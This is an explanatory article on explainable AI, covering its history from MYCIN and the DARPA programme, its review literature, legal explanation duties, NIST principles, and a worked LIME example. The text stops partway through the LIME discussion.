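# Explainable AI as a research field: its goals, its reviews, and whether explanations show that a system works as intended

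## What explainable AI is and how it became a research field

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the field of research on making the decisions of machine-learning systems understandable to people. Researchers build methods that produce explanations, and some test whether the explanations help anyone. The subject goes back to medical advice programs of the 1970s, but the field took its present form after about 2015, when systems that learn from data were spreading and often even their developers could not say how the systems reached their results. One of the field's main promises is that a person who can see why a system reached a particular decision can judge whether the system works as intended. To work as intended, a system must get right answers for reasons that will still hold once it is in use and that the people responsible for it would accept, so a good score on test data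 is not enough.

### Models, black boxes and explanations

Suppose a hospital wants to detect bloodstream infections early. Its records give each past patient's age, temperature, heart rate and white-cell count, and whether a doctor had ordered a blood culture, a laboratory test for bacteria in the blood. They also show which patients turned out to have an infection. A model can use the first five items, called *features*, to estimate the probability that a patient has an infection. The model is a mathematical function f that takes a patient's features x and returns this estimate, f(x). The function contains adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, a computer changes them a little at a time to bring f(x) closer to the known outcomes. The parameters then stay fixed, and the hospital can apply f to patients whose outcome nobody knows yet.

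Whether anyone can follow f depends on its form. It might be a points rule that gives two points for a temperature above 38.5°C, one for a heart rate above 100 and one for an age over 70, and issues a warning at three points or more. A nurse could work out the score on paper. A model built so that people can read its decision rule directly is an *interpretable model*. A neural network could do the same job by multiplying the features by parameters, adding up the results, passing the sums through a simple curve, and feeding the outputs into another layer that repeats these steps. Large networks have millions or billions of parameters. Engineers can print them all, but a single parameter rarely corresponds to a medical idea, and a doctor could not learn from the printout why this patient triggered the warning. Such a network is a *black-box model* because people can see its inputs and outputs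 but cannot follow how the model gets from one to the other.

Researchers can use a separate method after training to produce a *post-hoc explanation* of a black box. A common kind is *feature attribution*, which gives each feature a score for its contribution to the output. Suppose the network gives one patient a risk of 0.80, while the average patient gets 0.10. An attribution method might divide the difference of 0.70 into 0.35 for temperature, 0.20 for heart rate, 0.10 for white cells and 0.05 for age. This is a *local explanation*, because it concerns one decision. A *global explanation* describes the model's overall behaviour, for instance that the estimated risk rises steeply when temperature is above 38.5°C. Neither kind can replace the other, because a feature that hardly matters on average can still decide the output in a particular case.

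Doctors order blood cultures when they already suspect an infection, so in the records an order predicts infection very well. A network could come to depend on the order. It would then score well in testing while mostly repeating the doctors' suspicions, and its warnings would go wrong as soon as the hospital began to order cultures for everybody. Researchers call a pattern a *shortcut* when it predicts the answer in the training data but has no real connection with the task.

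A local explanation that attributed most of the 0.70 to the culture order would reveal the shortcut, if it were accurate. *Faithfulness* is how accurately an explanation describes what the model computes. *Plausibility* is how convincing the explanation looks to a person. The scores above, with temperature and heart rate on top, are highly plausible because they resemble a doctor's own reasoning. If the network's output in fact depended mainly on the culture order, they are also unfaithful, and the doctor who reads them gains confidence in a model she ought to distrust. She can judge plausibility just by reading the explanation, but to judge faithfulness she would have to know what the network computes, and then she would hardly need the explanation.

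### Programs that could print their rules

Early explanation systems largely avoided this difficulty. MYCIN, developed at Stanford in the 1970s to advise doctors on infections and antibiotics, was an expert system, a program that applies rules supplied by human specialists. One of its rules was, roughly, that if the organism is Gram-negative and round, there is strongly suggestive evidence (0.8) that it is *Neisseria*.

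The first plan for MYCIN did not include explanation. MYCIN's developers recall in *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research* (1984) that Edward Shortliffe had added a debugging command, RULE, which displayed the current rule in the programming language LISP. At a weekly meeting, the team saw that showing the same rule in English would partly justify the program's question to a physician. Then, in a 1973 essay, Gorry, who worked on a kidney-disease program at MIT, argued that experts could improve such a program only if they could identify and correct the steps and facts behind a conclusion. Over the next two years, explanation became a major part of the project. Randall Davis turned RULE into WHY and added a second command, HOW.

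*Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, describes how the program explained its reasoning. Experts' rules were built from a library of 60 building blocks, each with an English template, so the program could translate any rule mechanically. During a consultation it also kept a tree of its goals and the rules it had tried for each. In one example, the program displays a question about whether the patient acquired the infection in hospital, and the doctor types WHY. The program prints that the answer will help to determine the organism's category, lists three facts already established about the organism, and gives the rule it is trying to apply: if the infection was not acquired in hospital, there is strongly suggestive evidence that the organism belongs to the enterobacteria. Typing WHY again moves one step up the tree and shows why the program needs the category.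 Typing HOW moves down the tree and shows how the program established a fact. For one of the three facts, it cites another rule; for the Gram stain, it cites the doctor's answer to question 11.

These explanations were local, and their account of the rules was faithful by construction, because the text on the screen was a translation of the rule that the program was running. A physician who thought a rule was wrong could point to it. Descriptions of the order in which the program tried its rules did not have this guarantee, because programmers had written them into the explanation routines by hand.

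Even so, the developers found the explanations inadequate. MYCIN did not store the reason a rule was true, meaning the mechanism that links its "if" to its "then", so a physician could see which rule had applied and still have no grounds for believing it. MYCIN also did not keep track of the conversation, and a simple question could mean four or five different things depending on what the user already knew. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research* also lists the purposes of explanations, which were understanding, debugging, education, acceptance and persuasion. Debugging and persuasion conflict when the system is wrong, because debugging needs an explanation that exposes the bad rule, while persuasion needs one that wins the user over. Acceptance mattered to the developers, and in their survey of 200 physicians, good explanations ranked as the most important requirement for a consultation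 program.

In some later systems, explanations were less closely tied to the computation. *Understanding XAI Through the Philosopher's Lens* (2024) describes REX, a 1992 system that used one knowledge base to solve a problem and another to explain the solution. REX reconstructed its argument after solving the problem, to make it easier to understand. Current post-hoc methods do something similar and carry the same risk that an explanation designed to be readable may not reflect how the program reached its answer.

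Research on explaining expert systems then declined as the systems themselves lost favour. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues, 2019) calls the period from the early 1990s to the early 2010s an "Explainability Winter". Some work continued on tutoring programs, probabilistic models and systems that reason from past cases. The revival, which the paper dates to the mid-2010s, had two causes. Users and outside parties could not defend decisions whose basis they did not know, and developers often did not understand their own systems.

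European data-protection rules, which many read as giving people a right to an explanation of automated decisions, added pressure for explainable AI and drew attention to it well beyond computer science. Mueller and colleagues repeat the computer scientist Ed Felten's list of four things people may object to when they call an algorithm inexplicable: it is secret, too complex to follow, unreasonable, or unjust. They think XAI methods may help with complexity. The other three complaints are harder for such methods to address. Even a perfectly clear explanation of the culture-order shortcut would not fix the hospital's model, although the hospital would then know the model was bad.

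### The DARPA programme

DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, joined the revival early. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, its call for proposals of 10 August 2016, attributes the difficulty of explaining AI systems partly to AI's success. Rule-based programs could print a trace of their steps, but they cost too much to build and coped badly with the complexity of the real world. Machine learning worked better but was harder to explain. DARPA wanted techniques that would let end users "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" AI systems. An explanation that raises a user's trust in a wrong answer fails the aim of appropriate trust.

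DARPA had in mind end users such as an intelligence analyst deciding which of an algorithm's recommendations to pursue, or an operator deciding when to send out an autonomous aircraft. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Gunning, 2016), a presentation that programme manager David Gunning gave to bidders the next day, lists six questions that such users cannot get answered. Two are about a single decision: why the system did this, and why it did not do something else. The other four are about the system in general. They include "When do you fail?" and "When can I trust you?", and also cover when it succeeds and how to correct an error. Answering the first two questions is a long way from answering the other four. For example, scores for one feverish patient help explain why the alarm went off, but the doctor cannot tell from them which patients the alarm will be wrong about.

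DARPA outlined three technical strategies but did not insist on any of them. "Deep explanation" meant altering neural networks so that they learn features people can recognise. The second was to build interpretable models. The third, "model induction", meant varying the inputs to a finished model, watching its outputs, and inferring a simpler model that approximates it.

DARPA's explainable AI program began in May 2017 and was planned to last four years. Gunning and Aha, in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (2019), describe eleven technical teams, mostly from universities, and a twelfth on the psychology of explanation, led by the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition. Among the technical teams, Raytheon BBN matched individual neurons to concepts such as wheels and handlebars, so that the system could report that it had labelled an object a bicycle because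 the object had both. The University of Texas at Dallas worked with decision trees and related models that people can inspect. Charles River Analytics added concepts to a network's input or removed them, and built a causal model of what changed. DARPA chose the word "explainable" over "interpretable" or "transparent" to signal its interest in how people understand explanations. Its planners believed that measuring an explanation's value required human subjects.

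Experiments were to compare up to four conditions: the system with its explanations, the same system without them, the system with partial explanations, and an ordinary system that gives no explanations. The Naval Research Laboratory was the independent evaluator. Gunning's presentation lists five kinds of measure, illustrated here with the hospital's infection warning.

| Measure | What it covers | In the hospital |
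|---|---|---|
| User satisfaction | Ratings of how clear and useful the explanation is | The doctor scores the list of features |
| Mental model | The user's picture of how the system works, including its weaknesses and what it will do next | She predicts which new patients will set off a warning |
| Task performance | Whether the user's own decisions get better | She treats more of the patients who need it |
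| Trust assessment | Whether the user relies on the system when that is right | She follows sound warnings and overrides false ones |
| Correctability | Finding and correcting errors | She notices the dependence on culture orders |

No row compares the explanation directly with the model's computation. Users could give an unfaithful explanation excellent satisfaction ratings, and the problem would become apparent, if at all, when they predicted the system's behaviour badly or trusted it when they shouldn't. In 2016 DARPA labelled correctability, the measure closest to checking a system, "extra credit" and warned bidders that correcting mistakes would be beyond most current techniques. Three years later, Gunning and Aha still included correctability in their diagram of the framework but left it out of their table of measurement categories.

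DARPA originally wanted the psychology team to deliver a computational model of explanation, software that could predict how well a given explanation would work on people, with the first version due in the 24th month. The schedule that Gunning and Aha published lists a "theoretical" model instead. This change suggests that psychology was not ready to supply such software. Without it, researchers have to test each new kind of explanation in a separate experiment with users.

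Matt Turek, who had taken over as programme manager, reported a total of 12,700 participants in such experiments in his July 2021 slides, *Explainable AI (XAI)*. Researchers guided 1,900 of them through a study, and the other 10,800 worked through one on their own, for example on the crowdwork site Mechanical Turk. Turek reports that people prefer systems that explain themselves, though this preference is little evidence that the explanations do any good. He found that explanations improve performance only when the task is hard enough for help to matter, and that the effort of interpreting them can make performance worse. He also reports that explanations help more when the AI is wrong and are especially valuable in unusual cases. This is the most encouraging lesson for anyone who hopes to use explanations as a check, but Turek states it in a single line and gives no effect size. *Brittle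 AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021) summarises one of the studies behind such lessons, which found that explanations improved players' understanding of an AI helper in a strategy game as well as their results with it.

DARPA began the programme assuming an "inherent tension" between accuracy and explainability. Gunning and Aha illustrate this with a notional graph, not based on measurements, that places deep learning at the accurate, opaque end and decision trees at the other. Turek reported that a team at Berkeley later used an explanation method to make a network more accurate. Their technique, Guided Zoom, compares the image regions behind a classification with the evidence the network relied on in training, and can change the classification when the two do not match. Accuracy rose from 82.3% to 85.0% on a set of bird photographs, from 86.9% to 88.3% on dogs, and from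 87.5% to 88.9% on aircraft. These gains are modest, but they count against the idea that every step towards explanation reduces accuracy. They do not show whether a model simple enough to read could match the network, since Guided Zoom still relies on a black-box network.

By 2021 DARPA had also widened its view of the *audience*, the people an explanation is for. The 2016 call was about end users. Turek's slides add developers, who want fine detail to repair a system, and policymakers and regulators, who want to know whether its pattern of decisions is defensible and meets the rules. An explanation that suits one group may be useless to another. For example, the engineer who maintains the infection model can work with thousands of attribution scores that the doctor on a night shift could not use.

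### Who works in the field and where they publish

Machine-learning researchers develop most explainable AI methods, and human-computer interaction researchers study how people use them. Theories of explanation in the other disciplines that Mueller and colleagues survey long predate the current field. Philosophers of science have analysed explanation as logical deduction, an account of causes, statistical inference, and something that depends on who is asking and why. Psychologists have found that a learner's goals affect what counts as a good explanation. Linguists have observed that explaining what a listener already understands can mislead, because the listener may conclude that they had missed something. Legal scholars write about what organisations owe the people affected by their automated decisions.

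Research on explainable AI appears at conferences and in publications from several fields. Gunning and Aha mention workshops at the main machine-learning conferences, such as the International Conference on Machine Learning, at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence, and at meetings on human-computer interaction, such as CHI and Intelligent User Interfaces. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) covers 82 papers, of which 44 appeared in computer-science publications, 31 in publications that combine computing and health care, and only 7 in publications devoted to health care. All but two date from 2019 or later. DARPA's programme has become a reference point for reviews of this literature. *A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2025), which deals with systems that support clinical decisions,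 limits its search to papers after 2017 because of the programme's launch.

The disciplines that contribute to explainable AI have mixed only to a limited extent. In *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI*, Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) reviewed the field's user studies and found that they were rather sparse and used hardly any findings about explanation from the cognitive and social sciences.

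## What the field's reviews say explanations are for

Papers that introduce new explanation methods rarely say what the methods are for. Christoph Molnar points this out in *Goals of Interpretability*, a chapter of his online textbook on such methods, and includes himself in the criticism because he added the chapter only in the third edition. To fill this gap, review papers collect the goals that researchers mention. Most of them list showing whether a system works as intended as a goal of explanations, but they use different names for it and differ on who should do the checking.

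### Four reasons to explain

In *Peeking Inside the Black-Box*, Adadi and Berrada (2018) surveyed 381 papers and listed four reasons for explaining AI systems: to justify, control, improve and discover. Later authors still use this list. *The role of causality in explainable artificial intelligence* (2023) defines each reason. Justifying means giving grounds for a particular decision, and so making sure that it does not come from bias. Controlling means understanding the system's behaviour well enough to find its flaws. Improving means raising accuracy or efficiency, and discovering means learning from the machine about relationships in the data.

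In the hospital with the infection warning, a doctor who has to defend giving antibiotics wants a justification. The engineer who suspects that the network depends on blood-culture orders wants control. She can improve the network if she finds that it relies on heart-rate readings from a faulty monitor and replaces the monitor. A researcher might notice that the network treats a slight fall in temperature as a warning sign in very old patients, and study why.

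Molnar reduces the list to three by counting control as part of improvement, reasoning that people look for errors in order to fix them. That is true of a developer, but a hospital considering a finished model cannot fix its flaws and still wants to know about them so that it can decide whether to buy.

Two of Molnar's examples also show the tension between using explanations for discovery and using them for control. In a competition to forecast water supply, he found that snow in the surrounding mountains was the most important feature, looked for better snow data, and improved his forecasts. He also mentions an image classifier that told wolves from dogs by the snow in the background, a classic example of a shortcut. Snow mattered to both models, and readers must already know something about rivers and wolves to tell the useful finding from the alarming one. Where nobody has that knowledge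 yet, which is where people hope for discoveries, a new shortcut and a new fact about the world can look the same.

Accounts differ on how much attention the field gives each reason. The philosopher Zerilli (2022) holds that most research in the field aims to let interested parties judge whether an automated decision is justified, with control and improvement as secondary aims. A much-cited 2019 review gives a rather different impression.

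### Nine goals and an audience

In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI): Concepts, Taxonomies, Opportunities and Challenges*, Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019) covered about 400 papers. They object that DARPA's definition emphasizes understanding and trust but leaves out other purposes, such as fairness. They start from the dictionary definition of an explanation as the details or reasons someone gives to make a thing clear. Because whether the details make it clear depends on the audience, they define an explainable AI as one that, for a given audience, produces details or reasons to make its functioning clear or easy to understand.

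Under this definition, how explainable a model is depends on its audience. Logistic regression, which adds up weighted features and turns the sum into a probability, is transparent to a statistician, but the review acknowledges that other people may need charts to follow it. The definition doesn't require the details to be true, so the network would qualify if an unfaithful list of scores made it seem clear to a doctor. Elsewhere, however, the review describes an explanation as an accurate proxy for the decision-maker, so the definition probably assumes that the details are true.

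They then sort the literature by nine goals. The last column below shows the number of papers they list under each goal, and a paper can appear more than once.

| Goal | What an explanation should help people do | Main audiences | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informativeness | Relate the model's output to their own decision, usually by seeing relations inside the model | Everyone | 111 |
| Transferability | See where the model stops being valid, and reuse it elsewhere | Domain experts, data scientists | 50 |
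| Accessibility | Take part in developing a model without technical training | Product owners, managers, affected users | 31 |
| Confidence | Judge how stable and robust the model is | Domain experts, developers, managers, regulators | 15 |
| Fairness | Find bias in the data or the decisions | Affected users, regulators | 14 |
| Trustworthiness | Be confident that the model will act as intended | Domain experts, affected users | 9 |
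| Interactivity | Adjust the model and interact with it | Domain experts, affected users | 8 |
| Causality | Find possible causal links to test further | Domain experts, managers, regulators | 7 |
| Privacy awareness | Notice when a model has stored private information | Affected users, regulators | 1 |

Informativeness is by far the most common goal. It is also easy to claim, because nearly any method that outputs something about a model gives somebody information. Trustworthiness is more demanding. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues describe it as confidence that a model "will act as intended" when it faces a given problem, and they report that several authors call it the primary aim of explainable AI. Only nine papers in their table have it as a goal. They add that trustworthiness is hard to quantify, that a model can be trustworthy without being explainable, and that a model isn't explainable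 just because it induces trust.

The concern is somewhat less neglected than the low number suggests, because other rows cover parts of it. Whether the infection warning will still work after the hospital changes its testing policy is a question of transferability, and whether it works as well for women as for men is a question of fairness. But a researcher can study any one of these topics without asking whether the model as a whole does its job.

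The review is also inconsistent about how much an explanation can establish. Its introduction presents interpretability as a way to ensure that only meaningful variables drive the output and that a true causal relationship underlies the model's reasoning. Its discussion of causality says that a model discovers only correlations in its training data, which may not be enough to reveal cause and effect. The later passage is sounder, because temperature and culture orders both correlate with infection, and a faithful explanation would report the network's use of either in the same way.

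### Builders, users and the people affected

In *Explaining Explanations in AI*, Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2019) separate two sets of questions that people tend to confuse when they talk about "explanation". Developers ask whether a system is working as intended, whether its decisions seem sensible and whether it complies with equality law. People subject to its decisions ask whether they are being treated fairly and what they could do differently to get a better result next time.

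An answer to one set of questions may be of little use for the other. Suppose a bank tells a rejected applicant that £3,000 more in annual income would have got her the loan. She now knows what to aim for, but the bank's engineers have learned only about one applicant near the line between approval and rejection, and very little about the thousands of other decisions the model made that month.

Mittelstadt and colleagues also doubt that the field's usual methods can answer the builders' question. Most of these methods fit a simple model to the behaviour of a complicated one. They compare the result to Newtonian physics, which works well for everyday engineering but fails at very large and very small scales. An engineer who knows the limits of such an approximation can use it safely, but it may mislead someone who receives it as "the explanation" without being told where it fails. They argue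 that a local explanation is no evidence that the model overall is trustworthy or acceptable, because it describes only the small part of the model that bears on one decision.

Langer, Oster and colleagues (2021), in *What Do We Want From Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)?*, expand the list to five groups: users, developers, affected parties, regulators, and deployers, who decide where to use a system. From more than 100 publications, they collected 29 "desiderata", or things that these groups want from AI systems. Some of these conflict with other people's interests. For example, a job applicant may want to know why she scored badly on a selection test, but if the employer tells every applicant, later ones can game the test.

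Their main contribution is a model of how an explanation could satisfy any of these wishes. A method produces information, the information changes a person's understanding of the system, and that understanding affects how far the wish is satisfied. Context influences the last two steps. Separating the steps helps locate a failure. If the infection model's dependence on culture orders goes unaddressed, the method may have given the doctor false information, she may have been unable to make sense of correct information at three in the morning, or she may have understood it but had no authority to switch the warning off.

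Langer and colleagues also distinguish between whether a system has a property, such as fairness, and whether a person can tell if it does. Explanations mostly help with the second. For example, an explanation can show a regulator that a system is unfair, but this does not by itself make the system fairer.

Langer and colleagues use *verification* to mean the wish to check whether a system does what it is supposed to do. They list 13 papers that connect explanation with verification and nearly 80 that connect it with trust, by which they mean an appropriate level of trust. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues found only nine papers on trustworthiness among a much larger number. The two teams use the words a little differently, but much of the gap probably comes from how they chose papers. Langer and colleagues searched for publications that call explainable AI indispensable for some purpose, while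 the earlier review included many papers that simply present a method. Trust seems to come up more in arguments for the field than in the stated aims of people building its tools. Most of the papers in Langer and colleagues' table claim a benefit but don't test for it.

The reviews disagree about who does the checking. Langer and colleagues assign verification to developers, while Barredo Arrieta and colleagues assign trustworthiness to domain experts and to the users affected by decisions. A developer can run thousands of cases and inspect the training data, whereas a patient, for example, has only her own case and whatever the hospital chooses to show her.

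### Legal duties to explain

Justifying a decision to the person it affects is a prominent goal largely because of law. Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021), in *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, cite the US Fair Credit Reporting Act and the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Under the GDPR, people subject to certain fully automated decisions can demand "meaningful information about the logic involved". Whether this gave them a right to an explanation of an individual decision was disputed for years.

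The EU Court of Justice largely settled the matter in February 2025, in case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile-phone company had refused a customer a contract worth about €10 a month after an automated credit assessment. The court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles applied to her data to reach the result. A complicated formula would not be enough, because she could not understand it, and neither would a detailed account of every step. Telling her the extent to which different personal data would have led to a different outcome might be enough. If the company claims trade secrets, it must give the information to the authority or court, which weighs both sides' interests.

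That kind of answer helps someone contest a decision, but it does much less than an audit. A credit model could give every customer an accurate answer of this kind and still rely on a shortcut.

The EU's AI Act adds duties for systems it classes as high-risk. Article 13 requires providers to make these systems transparent enough for deployers to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Article 86 gives people affected by certain decisions a right to a clear account of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right covers most of the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, including credit scoring and recruitment. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems, as the National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. Article 13 will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III, and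 from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. Article 86 is in another chapter of the Act and was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. Because it depends on the same classification of high-risk uses, it is unclear how far anyone can rely on it before December 2027.

### Four principles from a standards body

Phillips and colleagues, in a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), say more than most reviews about what makes an explanation good. Their first principle, *explanation*, requires only that a system supply some evidence or reasons for its outputs or processes. The second, *meaningful*, requires that the intended recipient understand what the system supplies. The third, *explanation accuracy*, requires that the explanation correctly reflect how the system produced the output. The fourth, *knowledge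 limits*, requires that a system operate only in conditions it was designed for and only when it is sufficiently confident in its answer.

Explanation accuracy is roughly what other authors call faithfulness, and the NIST team distinguishes it from decision accuracy. A system can reach a right answer but misreport how it did so, or accurately explain how it made a mistake. The principle covers what DARPA's five measures left out, although the NIST team says that researchers are still working out how to measure it.

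An accurate explanation is not always meaningful to its audience, and a meaningful one may leave out most of the detail. A full technical account may be correct but useless to most readers. A town with minutes to act needs a tornado warning, even though the warning explains almost nothing. The NIST report finds that whether accuracy or meaningfulness matters more is a central disagreement in the literature.

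The example for knowledge limits is a program that identifies birds. Given a photograph of an apple, it should report that it found no bird, and given a blurred bird, it should report that the picture is too poor to name the species. This partly answers DARPA's question "When do you fail?" An infection model trained on adults should likewise decline to rate a newborn. A model's reliance on culture orders is harder to catch this way, because a patient who has had a culture ordered is an ordinary case for the model. A network that reported this reliance plainly and accurately could satisfy the first three principles and still be a bad model, because those principles are standards for explanations.

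### How reviews classify the methods

Barredo Arrieta and colleagues divide the field into transparent models and post-hoc methods for explaining models that are not transparent. They distinguish three degrees of transparency. A model is *simulatable* if a person can work through all of it, as a nurse can with a three-line points rule. If the rule grew to 400 lines, she could still understand each line but could not keep the whole rule in mind, and it would only be *decomposable*. The weakest degree, *algorithmic transparency*, requires that people can analyse mathematically how the model gets from input to output. The review's six categories of post-hoc methods are text, visualisation, local explanation, examples, simplified models and feature relevance. These categories overlap considerably. For example, a chart of one patient's attribution scores belongs in at least three.

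Other reviews divide the field differently. *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Schwalbe and Finzel, 2021) is a survey of more than 70 surveys. It merges terms that mean the same thing and arranges them in the order in which someone would build an explanation system. The first part covers the problem, meaning the model's task and how readable the model already is. The second covers the component that generates the explanations, including the input it needs, the form of its output and whether the user can interact with it. The third covers the metrics for judging the result, which differ in whether they need human judgement and whether they need the complete system at work.

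A hospital could use this as a checklist. Its model for classifying patient records is a black box because the vendor keeps the parameters secret, so the explanation method has to work from inputs and outputs alone. Doctors have little time, so the explanations should be short. A few such answers rule out most of the available methods. Schwalbe and Finzel say the builder should settle the requirements of the particular use before any of this, but they leave that analysis out of their scope and refer readers to Langer and colleagues. The hospital might therefore choose a method that meets every technical requirement without knowing whether it would reveal a dependence on culture orders.

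### Unsettled definitions and open problems

The literature still has no agreed definitions of interpretability and explainability. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues treat interpretability as a passive property of a model, the degree to which it makes sense to a human observer, and explainability as something active, the steps a model takes to clarify what it does. *Explainable AI (XAI): A Systematic Meta-Survey of Current Challenges and Future Opportunities* (Saeed and Omlin, 2021) quotes three incompatible pairs of definitions, including one from Barredo Arrieta and colleagues, and then adds its own. In that pair, explainability provides insights to a target audience to fulfil a need, and interpretability is the degree to which those insights make sense given what the audience knows. Zerilli also treats interpretability as a property of explanations and expressly denies that it is a property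 of systems.

If the hospital's neural network comes with a list of attribution scores that doctors find easy to follow, its interpretability is high on Saeed and Omlin's definition. On the first definition the network is still not interpretable, however good the list, because the list doesn't change the network's design. If a hospital's purchasing rules required "interpretable AI", the vendor could pass or fail depending on which definition the hospital used.

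Definitions of the field vary too. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) 2.0* (2023), a manifesto on open problems, says the main goal of explanations is to make a model understandable to its stakeholders. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (2025) collects several more definitions, including one that says the field explains decisions in non-technical terms so that people will trust and easily understand them. DARPA had the stricter aim of *appropriate* trust.

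Saeed and Omlin read 58 papers, 50 of them surveys, to collect all the problems that reviewers consider unresolved. They found calls for more formal rigour, meaning agreed definitions and ways to quantify explanations, in 23 of the papers, and no other item in more than ten. Without a satisfactory definition of interpretability, nobody can say whether a new method explains a model better than an old one. In most cases there is also no ground truth, meaning a known correct explanation to compare with a method's output.

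Reviewers rarely mention some topics closely related to checking a system. Only two of the 58 papers include a call for better techniques for debugging models, and only one includes a call for explanations of a system's competence. These figures show what reviewers chose to write about, which may differ from what researchers were doing. Still, if finding faults were the field's central purpose, one would expect more reviewers to ask for better ways to do it.

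### What "working as intended" means

The phrase "works as intended" doesn't specify whose intention counts. Saeed and Omlin hope that explanations will show whether a system serves the purpose it was designed for, rather than only the one it was trained for. They give the example of a system that controls cholesterol. Training might reward it only for how far its prescriptions would lower a patient's cholesterol, and not for whether patients keep taking the pills. The system would then meet its training objective, but a doctor who wanted healthier patients would say it doesn't work, and the patients might agree. An explanation is useful here if it shows the doctor or a patient that the objective left something out.

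The phrase can also mean either that the system's answers are accurate when measured or that it reaches them for acceptable reasons. Molnar retells a case that shows how much the two can differ. Researchers trained a model on hospital records to predict which patients with pneumonia would die. The model learned that patients with asthma were less likely to die than others, although asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. The records were accurate. Doctors had kept asthmatic patients alive by treating them earlier and more aggressively with antibiotics, but the model had no features describing that treatment.

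Suppose, with invented numbers, that 50 of every 1,000 asthmatic patients die when they get early treatment, and 200 would die without it. The model learns a risk of 5% for these patients, against 10% for everybody else. The hospital tests it on the next 1,000 asthmatic patients, who also get early treatment, and again 50 die. The model works as intended by measured accuracy, and a larger test of the same kind would confirm this. The hospital then starts sending home the patients the model rates as low-risk. The asthmatic patients among them no longer get the early treatment that kept their risk low, and their death rate rises to 20%.

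A doctor who judged the model by whether its reasons are acceptable would object on learning that it counts asthma in a patient's favour, before any patient was sent home. But her objection depends on how the model is used. An insurer that wants to forecast deaths under present care can accept the model's use of asthma, because asthma really does identify patients who get prompt treatment. Whether a model works as intended depends on what it is meant to do, so an explanation of the model can't settle the question unless the reader also knows its purpose.

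The accuracy standard can in principle catch the fault too, but only if the test includes asthmatic patients whom doctors left without early treatment, and no hospital would run that test. Where a realistic test is unethical, or has to wait for harm to occur, looking at the model's reasons has an advantage that more data of the usual kind will not remove. The advantage is smaller in other settings. Saeed and Omlin note that people can do without explanations when mistakes have no severe consequences, or when a problem is well studied and the system well tested in practice, as in sorting mail by postcode. Acceptable reasons are also not enough to show that a model works as intended, since it can use exactly the features a doctor would choose and still weigh them badly.

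Reviewers who write about checking systems tend to make modest claims. Molnar says that a company seeking approval for a medical device must show regulators that its model works as intended, and calls interpretability part of the solution. Langer and colleagues say that explanations help in some cases to determine whether a model works as intended. The asthma case is certainly one, but the researchers had used an interpretable model, and Molnar credits the discovery to that. Someone relying on local explanations of a black box would have needed to come across an asthmatic patient, use a method that correctly reported that asthma lowered the predicted risk, and notice that this was odd.

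## How a single decision is explained

Several methods could show a doctor how asthma affected a black-box model's output for one patient, but their results may differ. Most change the input and record how the output changes. The analyst decides which changes to try, so two competent analysts can get different scores for the same model and patient. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) reviewed 105 works on feature attribution and concluded that every method rests on assumptions of this kind, which researchers should report along with the scores.

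A simple example is a lender's model that uses two features, income and postcode, and returns the probability of refusal. For one applicant it returns 0.7. It would return 0.5 given only income, 0.6 given only the postcode, and 0.2 given neither. The example takes these four numbers as given, although it is difficult to define what a model returns when a feature is unknown.

### LIME

A black box may be too complicated to describe as a whole but still behave almost like a simple model near one particular input. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) proposed fitting a simple model to the black box's behavior near that input and showing people the simple model. They called the method LIME, for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations.

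LIME first redescribes the input as a list of components that a reader can recognise, each either present or absent. In a text the components are words, and in a photograph they are patches of similar neighbouring pixels. The computer then removes components at random, for instance by deleting words or greying out patches, and runs each altered input through the black box. After perhaps 5,000 such runs, it gives more weight to the altered inputs that are closest to the original and fits a simple model to the results. In symbols, the explanation of an input x is

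ξ(x) = argmin over g of L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g)

Here f is the black box and g is a candidate simple model, usually one that adds up a score for each component present. "Argmin" means the g that minimizes the sum on the right.

- πₓ measures closeness to x. Ribeiro and colleagues use πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²), where D is the distance between x and an altered input z, and the width σ sets how quickly the weight falls off.
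- L is the misfit. For each altered input, the computer squares the difference between the outputs of f and g, multiplies it by the closeness weight, and adds up the results.
- Ω is a penalty for complexity. Ribeiro and colleagues set it to zero for a model with at most K components and to infinity for anything longer, so in practice it limits the length of the explanation.

An exact search would take too long, so the program selects K components with a standard statistical technique and then fits their scores.

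The lender's applicant has two features, so there are only four possible inputs: both features, income alone, the postcode alone, and neither. Suppose the complete input has weight 1, inputs that lack one feature have weight 0.5, and the empty input has weight 0.25. The best simple model then starts at 0.29 and adds 0.17 for income and 0.27 for the postcode. Its total, 0.72 before rounding, is close to the true output of 0.7. If the analyst chooses a smaller σ, so that the lower weights become 0.1 and 0.01, the scores for income and the postcode fall to 0.12 and 0.22, even though the lender's model hasn't changed. The fit now depends almost entirely on the effect of removing one feature while keeping the other, and removing income from a complete application lowers the output by only 0.1.

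In Ribeiro and colleagues' example, a model diagnoses a patient with flu, and the explanation the doctor sees is only a short list of symptoms with weights. Sneezing and headache count towards the diagnosis, and the absence of fatigue counts against it.

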